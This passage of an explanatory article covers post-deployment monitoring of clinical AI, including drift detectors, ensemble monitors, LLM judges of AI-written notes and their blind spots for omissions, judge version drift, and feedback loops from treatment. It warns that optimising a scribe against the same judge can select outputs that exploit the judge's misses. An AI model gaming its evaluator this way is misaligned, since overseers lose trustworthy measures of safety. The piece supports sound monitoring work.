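At the first site, agreement in individual sessions ranged from 44% to 89% and showed no trend. At the second, it ranged from 56% to 100%, and the odds of agreement rose by about 8% per session, which in the researchers' statistical model corresponds to a rise from about 71% agreement in the first session to 83% in the tenth. A trend at least this strong would arise by chance 2% of the time. But when the researchers plotted each reader separately, no reader's agreement crossed the control limits. One reader's agreement drifted upward, another's drifted downward,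 and the other two showed no sustained change.

The readers at the first site were experienced radiographers with time set aside for the sessions, while those at the second were senior trainee radiologists who fitted the sessions around clinical work and on-call duties. Tired or busy readers may accept more without checking, but with four readers at each site, this is only a guess.

A reader who agrees with an AI tool more often over time may be relying on it too much, or may have learned what it does well. Over-reliance is dangerous. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. But the agreement rate alone can't distinguish over-reliance from justified trust. Suppose a tool is correct on 85 of 100 X-rays, and a reader at first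 accepts 71 of its outputs, all of them correct. If the reader later accepts 12 more, agreement rises from 71% to 83%, whether or not those 12 are correct. The extra trust is justified if they are, but the reader is relying on the tool too much if they come from its 15 mistakes.

The FAMOS readers' results cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers had no correct answers to compare them with. The X-rays also varied in difficulty, so later sessions may have contained easier ones. A hospital could resolve this by testing readers on past X-rays whose diagnoses are certain, including some that the tool got wrong. If readers were becoming over-reliant, they would accept a larger share of the tool's wrong outputs over time.

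### Data shifts in seven Toronto hospitals

A change in an input matters to a tool only if it affects the tool's predictions. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built a detector based on this idea in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, published in *JAMA Network Open*. They used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020 to simulate the deployment of a model that predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

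The tool had 91 inputs, too many to compare easily one by one. The detector instead runs data from two groups of patients through a model trained on the first group and compares the two sets of predictions, so it needs no outcomes for the new patients. It compares them using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which is large when patients resemble others in their own group more than those in the other group. The researchers chose this combination of model and statistic after trying several on data they had deliberately distorted.

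| Change or difference | Did the detector find a shift? |
|---|---|
| Age under 65 | Yes, and a larger one for younger groups |
| Sex | No |
| Admission from a nursing home or another acute hospital | Yes |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No |
| More sensitive troponin test (for heart damage) at two hospitals | No |
| Change in the number of BNP tests (for heart failure) at one hospital | Yes |
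| Change in the number of D-dimer tests (for blood clots) at the same hospital | Yes |
| Covid-19 period as a whole | No |
| April 2020, in a 14-day window | Yes |

The upgrade of the troponin test caused no detectable shift, though a hospital would expect such a change to cause trouble. Changes in how often doctors ordered two other tests did cause detectable shifts. After both shifts, the tool's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12, and after the BNP shift its AUC for patients with diseases of the nervous system fell by 0.26. A monitor should therefore track how often doctors order each test as well as the results.

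The pandemic result shows the value of a short window. The first wave stood out in the data for April 2020 but disappeared when the researchers combined that month with the quieter months around it. But a shorter window contains fewer patients, which makes small changes harder to detect.

The detector could not identify which shifts were harmful. The researchers learned that afterwards from the deaths in the records. They also tested retraining the model whenever the detector found a shift, and they report that during the pandemic retraining raised the AUC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model alone. That gain is implausibly large, because the unchanged model would have had to be little better than chance, or worse, and the retrained one close to perfect. Retraining may well have helped, but a hospital should not plan around a gain of that size.

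### Five models that check a sixth

All these methods look at groups of patients. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor built at Stanford University that also gives a warning about a single reading. The team trained five models to detect bleeding in the brain on CT scans, the same task as the commercial tool they were monitoring. Each model reads every scan independently. The more models agree with the tool, the more confident a radiologist can be in its reading. The method needs nothing from the tool except its answer, so it suits commercial products whose inner workings are secret.

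The researchers tested the monitor on 2,919 scans, of which 1,315 showed a bleed.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the tool | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The 138 unanimous errors are the most worrying result. They make up 23% of the tool's 592 errors, and 117 of them were missed bleeds. Most of the 138 involved a very faint bleed or something that looked like one, so the tool and the models checking it got the same scans wrong. In these cases the monitor would have made a radiologist more confident in a wrong answer.

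For scans on which the models disagreed with the tool, the benefit depended on how common bleeds were. The researchers resampled the scans to imitate different departments and assumed that a radiologist who took a second look would always be right. They counted a reported bleed as doubtful if two or fewer of the five models agreed with the tool, and a report of no bleed as doubtful only if all five disagreed.

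| Tool's reading | Share of scans with a bleed | Relative gain in accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% |
| Bleed | 15% | 11% | 0.45% |
| Bleed | 5% | 38% | 0.14% |
| No bleed | 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| No bleed | 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| No bleed | 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that when the tool reports no bleed and bleeds are uncommon, the gain does not justify the false alarms. That seems too strict to us, because a missed bleed can kill and a second look takes minutes. Taken at face value, the last row means three or four unnecessary second looks for each missed bleed that a radiologist finds.

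The Stanford group also suggests that hospitals track the level of agreement from week to week, because a fall might mean that the patients or the scanners had changed. It has not tested this use. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), a later policy brief, adds that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race. It also notes that training the models for each new task requires a new set of scans with known diagnoses, which few hospitals have the staff to prepare.

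### Second models that judge written notes

Drafted notes have no later outcome to check them against, and clinicians cannot compare them with the consultations as fast as the tools write them. One company's product drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week, according to Abou Mrad and colleagues. Hospitals and suppliers therefore use a second language model as a judge. It receives the transcript, the note and a list of criteria, such as whether the note includes every change of medication, and returns a score or a list of errors. Although the judge is also a machine-learning system, it is part of the monitor.

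LLM judges detect added or altered content much better than missing facts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who also audited three commercial scribes, made 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and added or altered content in 202. The team then measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, with 0.5 expected from guessing. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing facts.

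This weakness is serious because omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in AI-written notes in three published audits by people. Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine. Rewording the instructions or taking several votes did not help much. It helped to have the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The better of two versions of this method detected only 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones.

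Clinicians therefore need to read a random sample of the notes that the judge has passed, because reviewing only the flagged notes would not show how many errors the judge misses. Suppose the judge passes 950 of 1,000 notes and flags 50, of which 30 turn out to have an important error. Clinicians read 100 of the passed notes and find an important error in 6. That suggests about 57 of the 950 passed notes have one, so the judge flagged only about a third of the notes with important errors.

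Overall agreement between the judge and clinicians can hide the same problem. If 5 notes in 100 are unsafe, a judge that passes every note agrees with the clinicians 95% of the time. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reporting how many unsafe notes the judge missed. They also recommend hiding its verdicts from the clinicians who do the audit, so that the verdicts do not sway them.

They also warn against using the same judge to improve the tool and to measure the improvement. If a supplier tries 50 sets of instructions for its scribe and keeps the one with the highest score, it may select the set that produces mistakes the judge overlooks, and the score would rise even if the notes were no better.

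### When the judge changes

The judge can drift as well. It usually runs on another company's servers, and an update can suddenly change its scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports an example from outside medicine. When one version of a judge was replaced with the next, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score.

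A newer judge is not necessarily better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared four successive releases of one model on general question-answering and preference tests and found no reliable improvement from any release to the next. The latest release changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the two answers. Having the same judge vote several times added little because it tended to repeat its mistakes.

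If the average score of a hospital's notes falls, the notes or the judge may have changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two using a fixed set of examples that people have already scored. The current judge rescores these examples at regular intervals. Since the examples and the human scores stay the same, any change in the gap between its scores and the human scores must come from the judge.

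Li tested the method on ratings of chatbot answers and of summaries, but not on clinical text. With 200 fixed examples, one rescored after every fifth new item, the method detected a real change of judge version in 60 of 60 runs on the answers and 50 of 60 on the summaries. Detection typically took about 500 items. With only 50 examples, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on the answers and 4 of 60 on the summaries. The new version gave slightly higher scores, which is more dangerous for a hospital than lower scores because it can hide a real decline in the notes.

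Li also tested the common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test each time a new score arrives. In runs on chatbot answers where nothing had changed, this practice raised a false alarm 75% of the time, because each repeated test adds another chance of one. Li's own method, which accounts for constant checking, raised false alarms in about 3% of runs.

Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that fixed examples show whether the judge still treats old notes as it used to, but not whether it assesses the tool's current notes correctly. The hospital therefore still needs clinicians to audit new notes. The researchers propose plotting the clinicians' disagreements with the judge on a CUSUM chart. If disagreement rises while the scores on the fixed examples hold steady, the tool or the patients have probably changed, and the judge may be missing a new kind of error.

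### Harmless changes and hidden failures

Inputs can change a lot without making a tool less accurate. If the imaginary hospital opens a ward for young adults, the average age of its patients will fall and an input monitor will raise an alarm, but the sepsis score may still work just as well for each patient. With enough patients, a statistical test will also detect differences too small to matter.

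Some harmful changes don't show up in the data the monitor compares. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of a tool for diabetic retinopathy that performs well in a varied test group but is then used mainly in hospitals with poorer cameras. A monitor could detect this change from the type of camera, but only if somebody records it. Often nobody has recorded, or even identified, the characteristic that matters.

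Concept shift is even harder to detect, because better records of the inputs would not reveal it. If the mix of inputs stays the same, an unchanged tool produces the same mix of outputs, so monitoring them shows no change, however much the outcomes have changed. In one simulation, a tool's positive predictive value fell while the drift monitor gave no signal.

Suppose the sepsis score flags 100 of every 1,000 patients, and last year 20 of those 100 had sepsis. This year a circulating virus causes the same fever and fast pulse, and bacterial infections are less common. The score still flags 100 patients, and their readings look the same as last year's, but only 10 have sepsis. The positive predictive value has halved, but the T² values, the CUSUM chart and the share of patients flagged are all normal.

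## Checking predictions against patient outcomes

To discover that the circulating virus had halved the sepsis score's positive predictive value, the hospital would have had to find out which flagged patients had sepsis. A hospital that has confirmed outcomes can calculate several measures of accuracy, which reveal different hazards.

### Missed patients and needless alerts

Suppose the imaginary hospital checks 1,000 patients, 40 of whom had sepsis.

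| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged the patient | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Tool did not flag the patient | 20 | 880 | 900 |

Three measures come directly from this table.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with sepsis whom the tool flagged | 20 of 40, or 50% |
| False positive rate | Share of patients without sepsis whom the tool flagged | 80 of 960, or 8.3% |
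| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 20 of 100, or 20% |

Sensitivity measures the first hazard in the hospital's log, the missing alert. The other two concern needless alerts. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out that sensitivity is calculated among patients who had the outcome, which nobody knew at the time of the prediction, while positive predictive value is calculated among patients the tool flagged. A nurse who receives an alert needs the positive predictive value. But a tool with a high positive predictive value can still be unsafe. If this tool had sent one correct alert and no others, its positive predictive value would have been 100%, and 39 patients would have gone without a warning.

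None of these measures shows how early an alert came. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the updated Epic model silently during 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. It flagged 62% of sepsis cases in advance, but the median warning came two hours before sepsis began, and a quarter came 45 minutes or less before. A hospital that lists late alerts as a hazard therefore has to track warning time separately.

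The result also depends on whether the hospital counts stays or individual predictions. When Tuttle and colleagues counted each hospital stay once, the positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour, it was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Counting stays shows whether a patient received a warning, but the hourly figure is closer to what staff experience. If a hospital switched from counting stays to counting predictions, its reported positive predictive value would fall sharply even if the system performed as well as before.

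### Calibration

A tool is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. Among 200 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 20 should have the outcome. The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of observed events divided by the number the tool predicted. A ratio above 1 means the tool underestimates risk.

Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. In 894 women it had an AUC of 0.91, so it ranked patients well. Its observed-to-expected ratio was 1.23, meaning 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold that doctors often use to recommend more extensive surgery.

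Opposite errors can also cancel out in an average. If a tool underestimates the risk of the sickest patients and overestimates everyone else's, the ratio may still be 1. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend plotting predicted against observed risk over the whole range. This works only for tools that predict a probability. The Epic score runs from 0 to 100, but a score of 25 does not mean a 25% risk, so a hospital first has to work out how often patients with each score develop sepsis.

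### Differences between groups of patients

Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the sepsis model's accuracy by age, using the same alert threshold for everyone.

| Age | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 8.9% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 32% | 14% |

The model had its highest positive predictive value in the youngest group, even though it missed about two thirds of the sepsis cases there. The AUC was also higher in this group (0.87) than in the oldest (0.75). In the oldest group, the main problem was needless alerts, which affected nearly a third of the patients without sepsis. The overall sensitivity of 62% does not reveal either problem. The sensitivity for the youngest group is uncertain because it is based on only 54 cases, but its plausible range of about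 24% to 49% is still well below the oldest group's sensitivity.

Gaps in accuracy between patient groups can also change after release. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained three models on operations at US Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals in 2013, then tested them every quarter on operations from 2014 to 2023. The models predicted death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but its accuracy fell faster for Black patients, even though race was not one of its inputs.

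The researchers also tried recalibrating each model whenever its calibration worsened in the whole population, which happened twice for the death model, six times for the readmission model and four times for the pneumonia model. Recalibration made the pneumonia model more accurate for both racial groups but did not close the gap between them. Whether a gap grew or shrank also depended on the measure used. Between women and men, the pneumonia model's gap in accuracy widened while its gap in calibration narrowed.

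The study covered 1.74 million operations, but the estimates for women, who had only 9% of them, were still imprecise. Getting precise estimates is much harder for a single hospital. If its tool catches 6 of 10 sepsis cases in a small group, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 31% to 83%. The hospital may have to combine a year or more of data, or pool its results with other hospitals that use the same tool.

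### The Veterans Affairs risk score

The largest example of this kind of checking is of the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, which is used in primary care rather than on wards. Each week it ranks more than five million US veterans by their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs use it to decide who may need extra support and to measure the quality of care. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined 27.8 million observations from 7.2 million veterans.

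Kolla and colleagues took one score per veteran from each December between 2016 and 2020 and checked the outcome the following March. They counted veterans with scores in the top 10% as flagged. Between the first and last years, the positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the false positive rate rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. They calculate that this rise meant 18,288 more false positives in the final year, when the score flagged about 549,000 people.

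Nineteen of the score's input variables had also shifted markedly, including telephone consultations, hospital admissions and some blood tests. The researchers retrained the model on the 2016 records without these variables, first removing all of them and then one type at a time. Neither approach reduced the drift on any measure.

### Fewer events or a worse score?

The outcome itself had become rarer. In the first year 3.76% of veterans went into hospital or died within 90 days, compared with 2.97% in the last. Positive predictive value depends on this rate:

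PPV = (sensitivity × rate) / (sensitivity × rate + false positive rate × (1 − rate))

The middle column shows how much of the fall comes from rarer outcomes. It changes the outcome rate but keeps the sensitivity and false positive rate as they were, using the study's figures scaled to 10,000 veterans.

| Per 10,000 veterans | December 2016 scores | If only the outcome rate had changed | December 2020 scores |
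|---|---|---|---|
| Had the outcome | 376 | 297 | 297 |
| Flagged, had the outcome | 182 | 144 | 142 |
| Flagged, did not have it | 817 | 824 | 857 |
| Positive predictive value | 18.2% | 14.9% | 14.2% |

(The first and last percentages differ slightly from the published ones because of rounding.) Rarer outcomes alone would have caused 3.3 points of the 4-point drop in positive predictive value.

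Even this understates their effect. The score always flags a tenth of veterans, so when fewer of them have the outcome, the number of false positives has to rise. If sensitivity and the number of people flagged stay the same, the positive predictive value becomes 14.4% and the false positive rate 8.8%. Almost all of the 18,288 extra false positives would have appeared even if the score had ranked veterans as well as before. This also explains why dropping the shifted variables did not help, since changing the score's inputs does not change how many veterans have the outcome.

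Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) mention a simple adjustment for this in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*. It is called lift, and it is the positive predictive value divided by the outcome rate. The CAN score's lift was 4.8 in both years, so flagged veterans remained nearly five times as likely as the average veteran to have the outcome. The AUC was also stable.

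The score's probabilities became less accurate. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both years, but the observed rate fell, which lowered the observed-to-expected ratio from about 1.0 to 0.8. Kolla and colleagues found poor calibration among the veterans at highest risk, where decisions matter most. Recalibration would correct the probabilities but would not change who is in the top tenth.

Overall accuracy, the share of all predictions that were correct, gave no warning, because it was 89.9% in both years.

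Kolla and colleagues link the drift mainly to the Covid-19 pandemic, when people may have stayed away from hospitals. However, the largest fall came earlier. Positive predictive value dropped from about 18% for the December 2018 scores to 15.7% for the December 2019 scores, whose 90-day outcome period was mostly over before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals. The outcome rate also fell, from 3.89% to 3.13%. Neither of the study's two shorter comparisons, 2016 with 2018 and 2019 with 2020, covers this drop. Veterans may have been healthier, or the VA may have recorded fewer of their admissions. In the second case, some of the false positives would be errors in the outcome data.

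### Why the fall still matters to users

A nurse who telephones 100 flagged veterans now reaches 14, instead of 18, who will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. Net benefit, a measure that Van Calster and colleagues recommend, quantifies this change. It is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, with each false positive weighted by its harm relative to the benefit of a true positive.

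Suppose the VA is willing to make nine unnecessary calls to reach one veteran who needs help. Per 10,000 veterans, the net benefit was 182 − 817/9, or about 91, in the first year and 142 − 857/9, or about 47, in the last. It fell by nearly half although the score ranked people almost as well as before. Retraining would do little about this. Flagging fewer people might help, because the veterans with the highest scores are the most likely to need the call.

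The fall also affects a measure of quality, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. This share hardly changed, from 2.9% for the 2018 scores to 2.8% for the 2020 scores. But among the flagged veterans who had a visit, the share who neither died nor went into hospital within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. Managers who looked only at the first measure could easily assume that the visits were reaching the same kind of patient as before. The care may have kept some of these veterans out of hospital, so they were not necessarily the wrong people to visit.

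### Outcomes that arrive late

Because the CAN score predicts events over 90 days and the VA recalculates it weekly, the outcomes for the latest 13 or so rounds of scores are always incomplete. Checking too early makes the score look worse than it is, since a veteran flagged as high risk who goes into hospital on day 60 would count as a false positive on day 30. The hospital should include only patients whose 90 days have ended. It can then plot the errors on a CUSUM chart.

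Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, show what can happen during the wait. They used a survey of mental health among technology workers to train a model that predicts whether a person has sought treatment. They then built a simulator that produces artificial respondents with similar characteristics. They kept the inputs the same but, over 20 steps, halved the strength of the link between symptoms that interfere with work and seeking treatment, as if people had begun to treat themselves.

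The model's positive predictive value (precision) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. None of the input monitors gave a reliable signal. One never raised an alarm, while another raised alarms at 14 of the 21 points measured, starting before the model got worse. All 14 were false alarms because the inputs had not changed.

The researchers also tested a detector that compared predictions with outcomes and raised an alarm when precision fell by more than five percentage points. They assumed 300 new people a day, so the simulation covered about five weeks.

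| When outcomes became known | First alarm |
|---|---|
| Immediately | About day 10 |
| After one week | About day 17 |
| After one month | None |
| After one year | None |

The third result follows from the simulation's length. With outcomes a month late, the drop on day 10 would have become visible around day 40, after the simulation ended. Even the first alarm may have been partly luck, because precision recovered at the next step before falling again.

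In a simulation, researchers know exactly what changed and when, which they never know in a hospital. They can therefore prove that a monitor can miss a certain kind of failure, and compare several monitors on the same failure. A simulation cannot show how often such changes happen in hospitals or how large they are, and this one did not use hospital records. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, found the same blind spot in payment-fraud data.

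A hospital can shorten the wait for outcomes by checking predictions against an earlier event. Andersen and colleagues cite a proposal to check a model of 30-day mortality against deaths in the first five days. This would reveal a sudden failure sooner. But patients who die within five days are probably the easiest to identify, so the model could become worse at predicting later deaths without any change in its five-day results.

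### Wrong and missing outcomes

An outcome can be available on time and still be a poor standard for checking predictions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* applies three definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. Sepsis-3 is common in research, SEP-1 is the basis for US hospital quality reports, and the Adult Sepsis Event is a public health definition.

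| Definition | Share of visits with sepsis | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

If a hospital changed from Sepsis-3 to SEP-1, the same tool's AUC would improve on the same patients, but its positive predictive value would fall by 40%. Different alert thresholds may explain some of the fall, but having fewer cases would be enough to cause much of it. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, which pools results from many models, reports higher AUCs when billing codes define sepsis. It treats billing codes and Sepsis-3 as different things to predict, so a lower AUC under Sepsis-3 does not mean a model is worse.

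Missing outcomes can be misleading because databases often treat an untested patient as a healthy one. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) studied what happens when doctors test some groups less often than others at the same level of risk. More cases in the less-tested group then go undetected and are recorded as healthy patients. Suppose a sepsis score flags 100 patients in each of two groups, and 20 of the flagged patients in each group have sepsis. If doctors confirm 18 cases in the first group and 10 in the second, the score's positive predictive value appears to be 18% in the first and 10% in the second, although the true value is 20% in both.

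Alerts can affect who gets tested. In the example at the start of this section, the tool flagged 20 of the 40 patients with sepsis. If doctors test all 20 because of the alerts, but only 10 of the 20 patients the tool missed, the records will show 30 cases and a sensitivity of 67% instead of 50%. To correct this, the hospital should include patients without alerts in its random reviews of records and, where justified, test them.

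### Which methods hospitals have tried

Andersen and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2023 for methods of monitoring clinical AI and found 39 sources, all from 2019 or later. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine reported that anyone had tested or used the method in patient care.

Measures such as sensitivity and positive predictive value were the most common, appearing in 27 sources. Eleven sources covered the AUC or similar measures of ranking, six covered calibration and three covered differences between groups of patients. Few sources gave reasons for the choice of measures. The only official guideline in the review contained little advice on specific measures and seemed to be based on the assumption that hospitals could easily obtain confirmed outcomes.

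El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched the literature up to February 2026 and included only empirical work, which left 18 studies and reports. Evidence from live monitoring was still scarce and came largely from radiology. In one study, a model's calibration worsened while its ability to rank patients stayed fairly stable, as happened with the CAN score. A hospital following the most common practice in either review would probably not check calibration.

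## When treatment changes the outcome that was predicted

A hospital can misjudge its tool even if it records every outcome correctly and on time, because the alerts may have changed the outcomes. For example, if a nurse receives an alert and calls a doctor, and the doctor's treatment keeps the patient well, the alert looks false in the records.

Suppose the imaginary hospital's tool predicts which patients will deteriorate. Of 1,000 patients, 60 would deteriorate without early treatment. The tool flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 60. Early treatment then prevents half of those 40 from deteriorating, so only 20 of the 100 flagged patients do. The positive predictive value falls from 40% to 20%, although the predictions are as good as before.

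The bottom row of this table shows a different hospital, where the tool really has become worse and treatment has no effect.

| Per 1,000 patients | Flagged, deteriorated | Not flagged, deteriorated | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before staff saw the alerts | 40 | 20 | 40% | 67% |
| Tool as good as before, treatment works | 20 | 20 | 20% | 50% |
| Tool worse, treatment has no effect | 20 | 40 | 20% | 33% |

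The last two rows have the same positive predictive value, but a total of 40 patients deteriorated in one and 60 in the other. A monitor should therefore track the outcome among all patients as well as among flagged ones. A lower total suggests that treatment prevented some deterioration but does not prove it, since the total would also fall if the hospital admitted healthier patients.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe how a tool can appear less accurate when the treatment it prompts works better. Their example is a tool that predicts low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. When clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure holds, the tool seems to have overestimated the risk.

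Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow the tool's recommendations. If they usually do, an apparent loss of accuracy may be a sign that the treatment is working. But clinicians can also follow useless alerts, so the hospital needs separate evidence that the treatment helps.

### Predictions that help to come true

Conversely, a poor prognosis can help bring about the predicted outcome if it leads staff to withhold treatment. In two examples from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a prediction of readmission may prompt help that keeps the patient at home, while a prediction of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies.

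Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. A patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a predicted chance of 9%, does not receive ECMO and dies. The death seems to confirm the prediction, even if ECMO would have saved the patient.

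Some of these patients would have died even with treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that the prediction still prevents anyone from learning what treatment would have achieved in such cases.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a tool can harm patients while its AUC rises. In the main example, a cancer centre wants to reduce overtreatment with palliative radiotherapy, so it uses a tool that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. The centre treats only patients whose predicted survival is good. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

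Invented numbers make the effect visible. Each group has 100 patients, and the centre used to treat everyone.

| | Alive at six months, before the tool | Alive at six months, after |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, still treated | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumour, no longer treated | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the tool | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients have died, and the tool separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

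### How to read a change in accuracy

A rise in AUC can accompany better or worse outcomes for patients, depending on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work this out for a simple case, in which a tool divides patients into two groups and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Whom the hospital treats now | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
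|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

Few hospitals fit this table exactly, because doctors usually treated some patients in both groups before they had the tool. The table also assumes that the mix of patients has not changed. It still shows that a tool can have a high AUC after release and be unsafe. In the researchers' numerical experiments, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without a large difference in how well treatment worked in the two groups.

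Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a tool was well calibrated on past data and stays well calibrated once it guides treatment, then either treatment has not changed or the change has not affected the predicted outcome. They conclude that such a tool is useless for treatment decisions, which goes a little too far, because a tool that let doctors stop an ineffective treatment with unpleasant side effects would stay calibrated and still help patients. But a hospital should worry if an alert meant to prevent deterioration stays perfectly calibrated after release, because this suggests that the alert is not preventing any.

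Van Amsterdam and colleagues also suggest that successful treatment could help explain results such as the Epic sepsis model's low accuracy at Michigan. The published figures make this explanation unlikely. The model missed 1,709 cases, so for its true sensitivity to have been 60%, it would have to have flagged about 2,560 patients who were heading for sepsis, and treatment would have to have prevented sepsis in two thirds of them.

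### Retraining on affected data

The usual advice is to update a tool when its accuracy falls, and Davis and colleagues describe surveillance systems that trigger such updates. But if accuracy fell because treatment prevented the predicted outcome, the update can introduce a fault into a tool that was working properly.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. The first version of a risk score identifies the danger, and doctors take patients off the drug. Analysts then train a second version on the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes. Patients listed as taking the drug have done well, so the new version underestimates its danger.

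Repeated retraining can make the predictions swing back and forth. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk without early treatment and a 20% risk with it, and staff treat anyone with a predicted risk above 30%.

| Version of the tool | Predicted risk | Do staff treat early? | Observed risk, used to train the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20% |

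Every second version leaves these patients without treatment, although each version accurately describes the data it learned from.

If staff respond more gradually, the predictions may settle. Suppose a predicted risk of *z* lowers the true risk to 0.4 × (1 − *z*). Successive versions then predict 40%, 24%, 30% and 28%, and end up near 29%. That final prediction is accurate when staff respond to the score, but without their response the risk would still be 40%. Liley and colleagues prove that which of the two patterns occurs depends on how strongly staff respond, and that even predictions that settle do not generally prevent as many bad outcomes as possible.

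The analysis assumes that each version is trained only on the latest data. Combining old and new data would dampen the swings, but it would also make it hard for analysts to tell the effect of treatment from ordinary drift.

Retraining makes the error in a self-fulfilling prediction worse. In the ECMO example, the transplant patients who were refused ECMO died, so the next version of the model lowers predicted survival for such patients from 9% to 0%. Better ECMO machines would not raise the prediction, because no such patient receives the treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. Those patients are useful evidence, but they may differ from the rest because a doctor saw some reason for hope in them.

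### Feng and colleagues' method

In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) developed a monitor that uses only patients who received standard care without the extra treatment. One of their motivating examples is TREWS, a sepsis alert that led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner. Clinicians' responses to TREWS depended on their earlier experience with it, so a hospital cannot assume that treatment habits will stay the same.

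Simply counting outcomes among untreated patients would be misleading. Suppose 800 untreated patients have a predicted risk of 10% and another 100 have a predicted risk of 40%. If the predictions are correct, 120 of the 900, or 13%, will have the outcome. If staff then grow to trust the tool and leave only 20 of the high-risk patients untreated, the share falls to 11%, although the tool is no better or worse.

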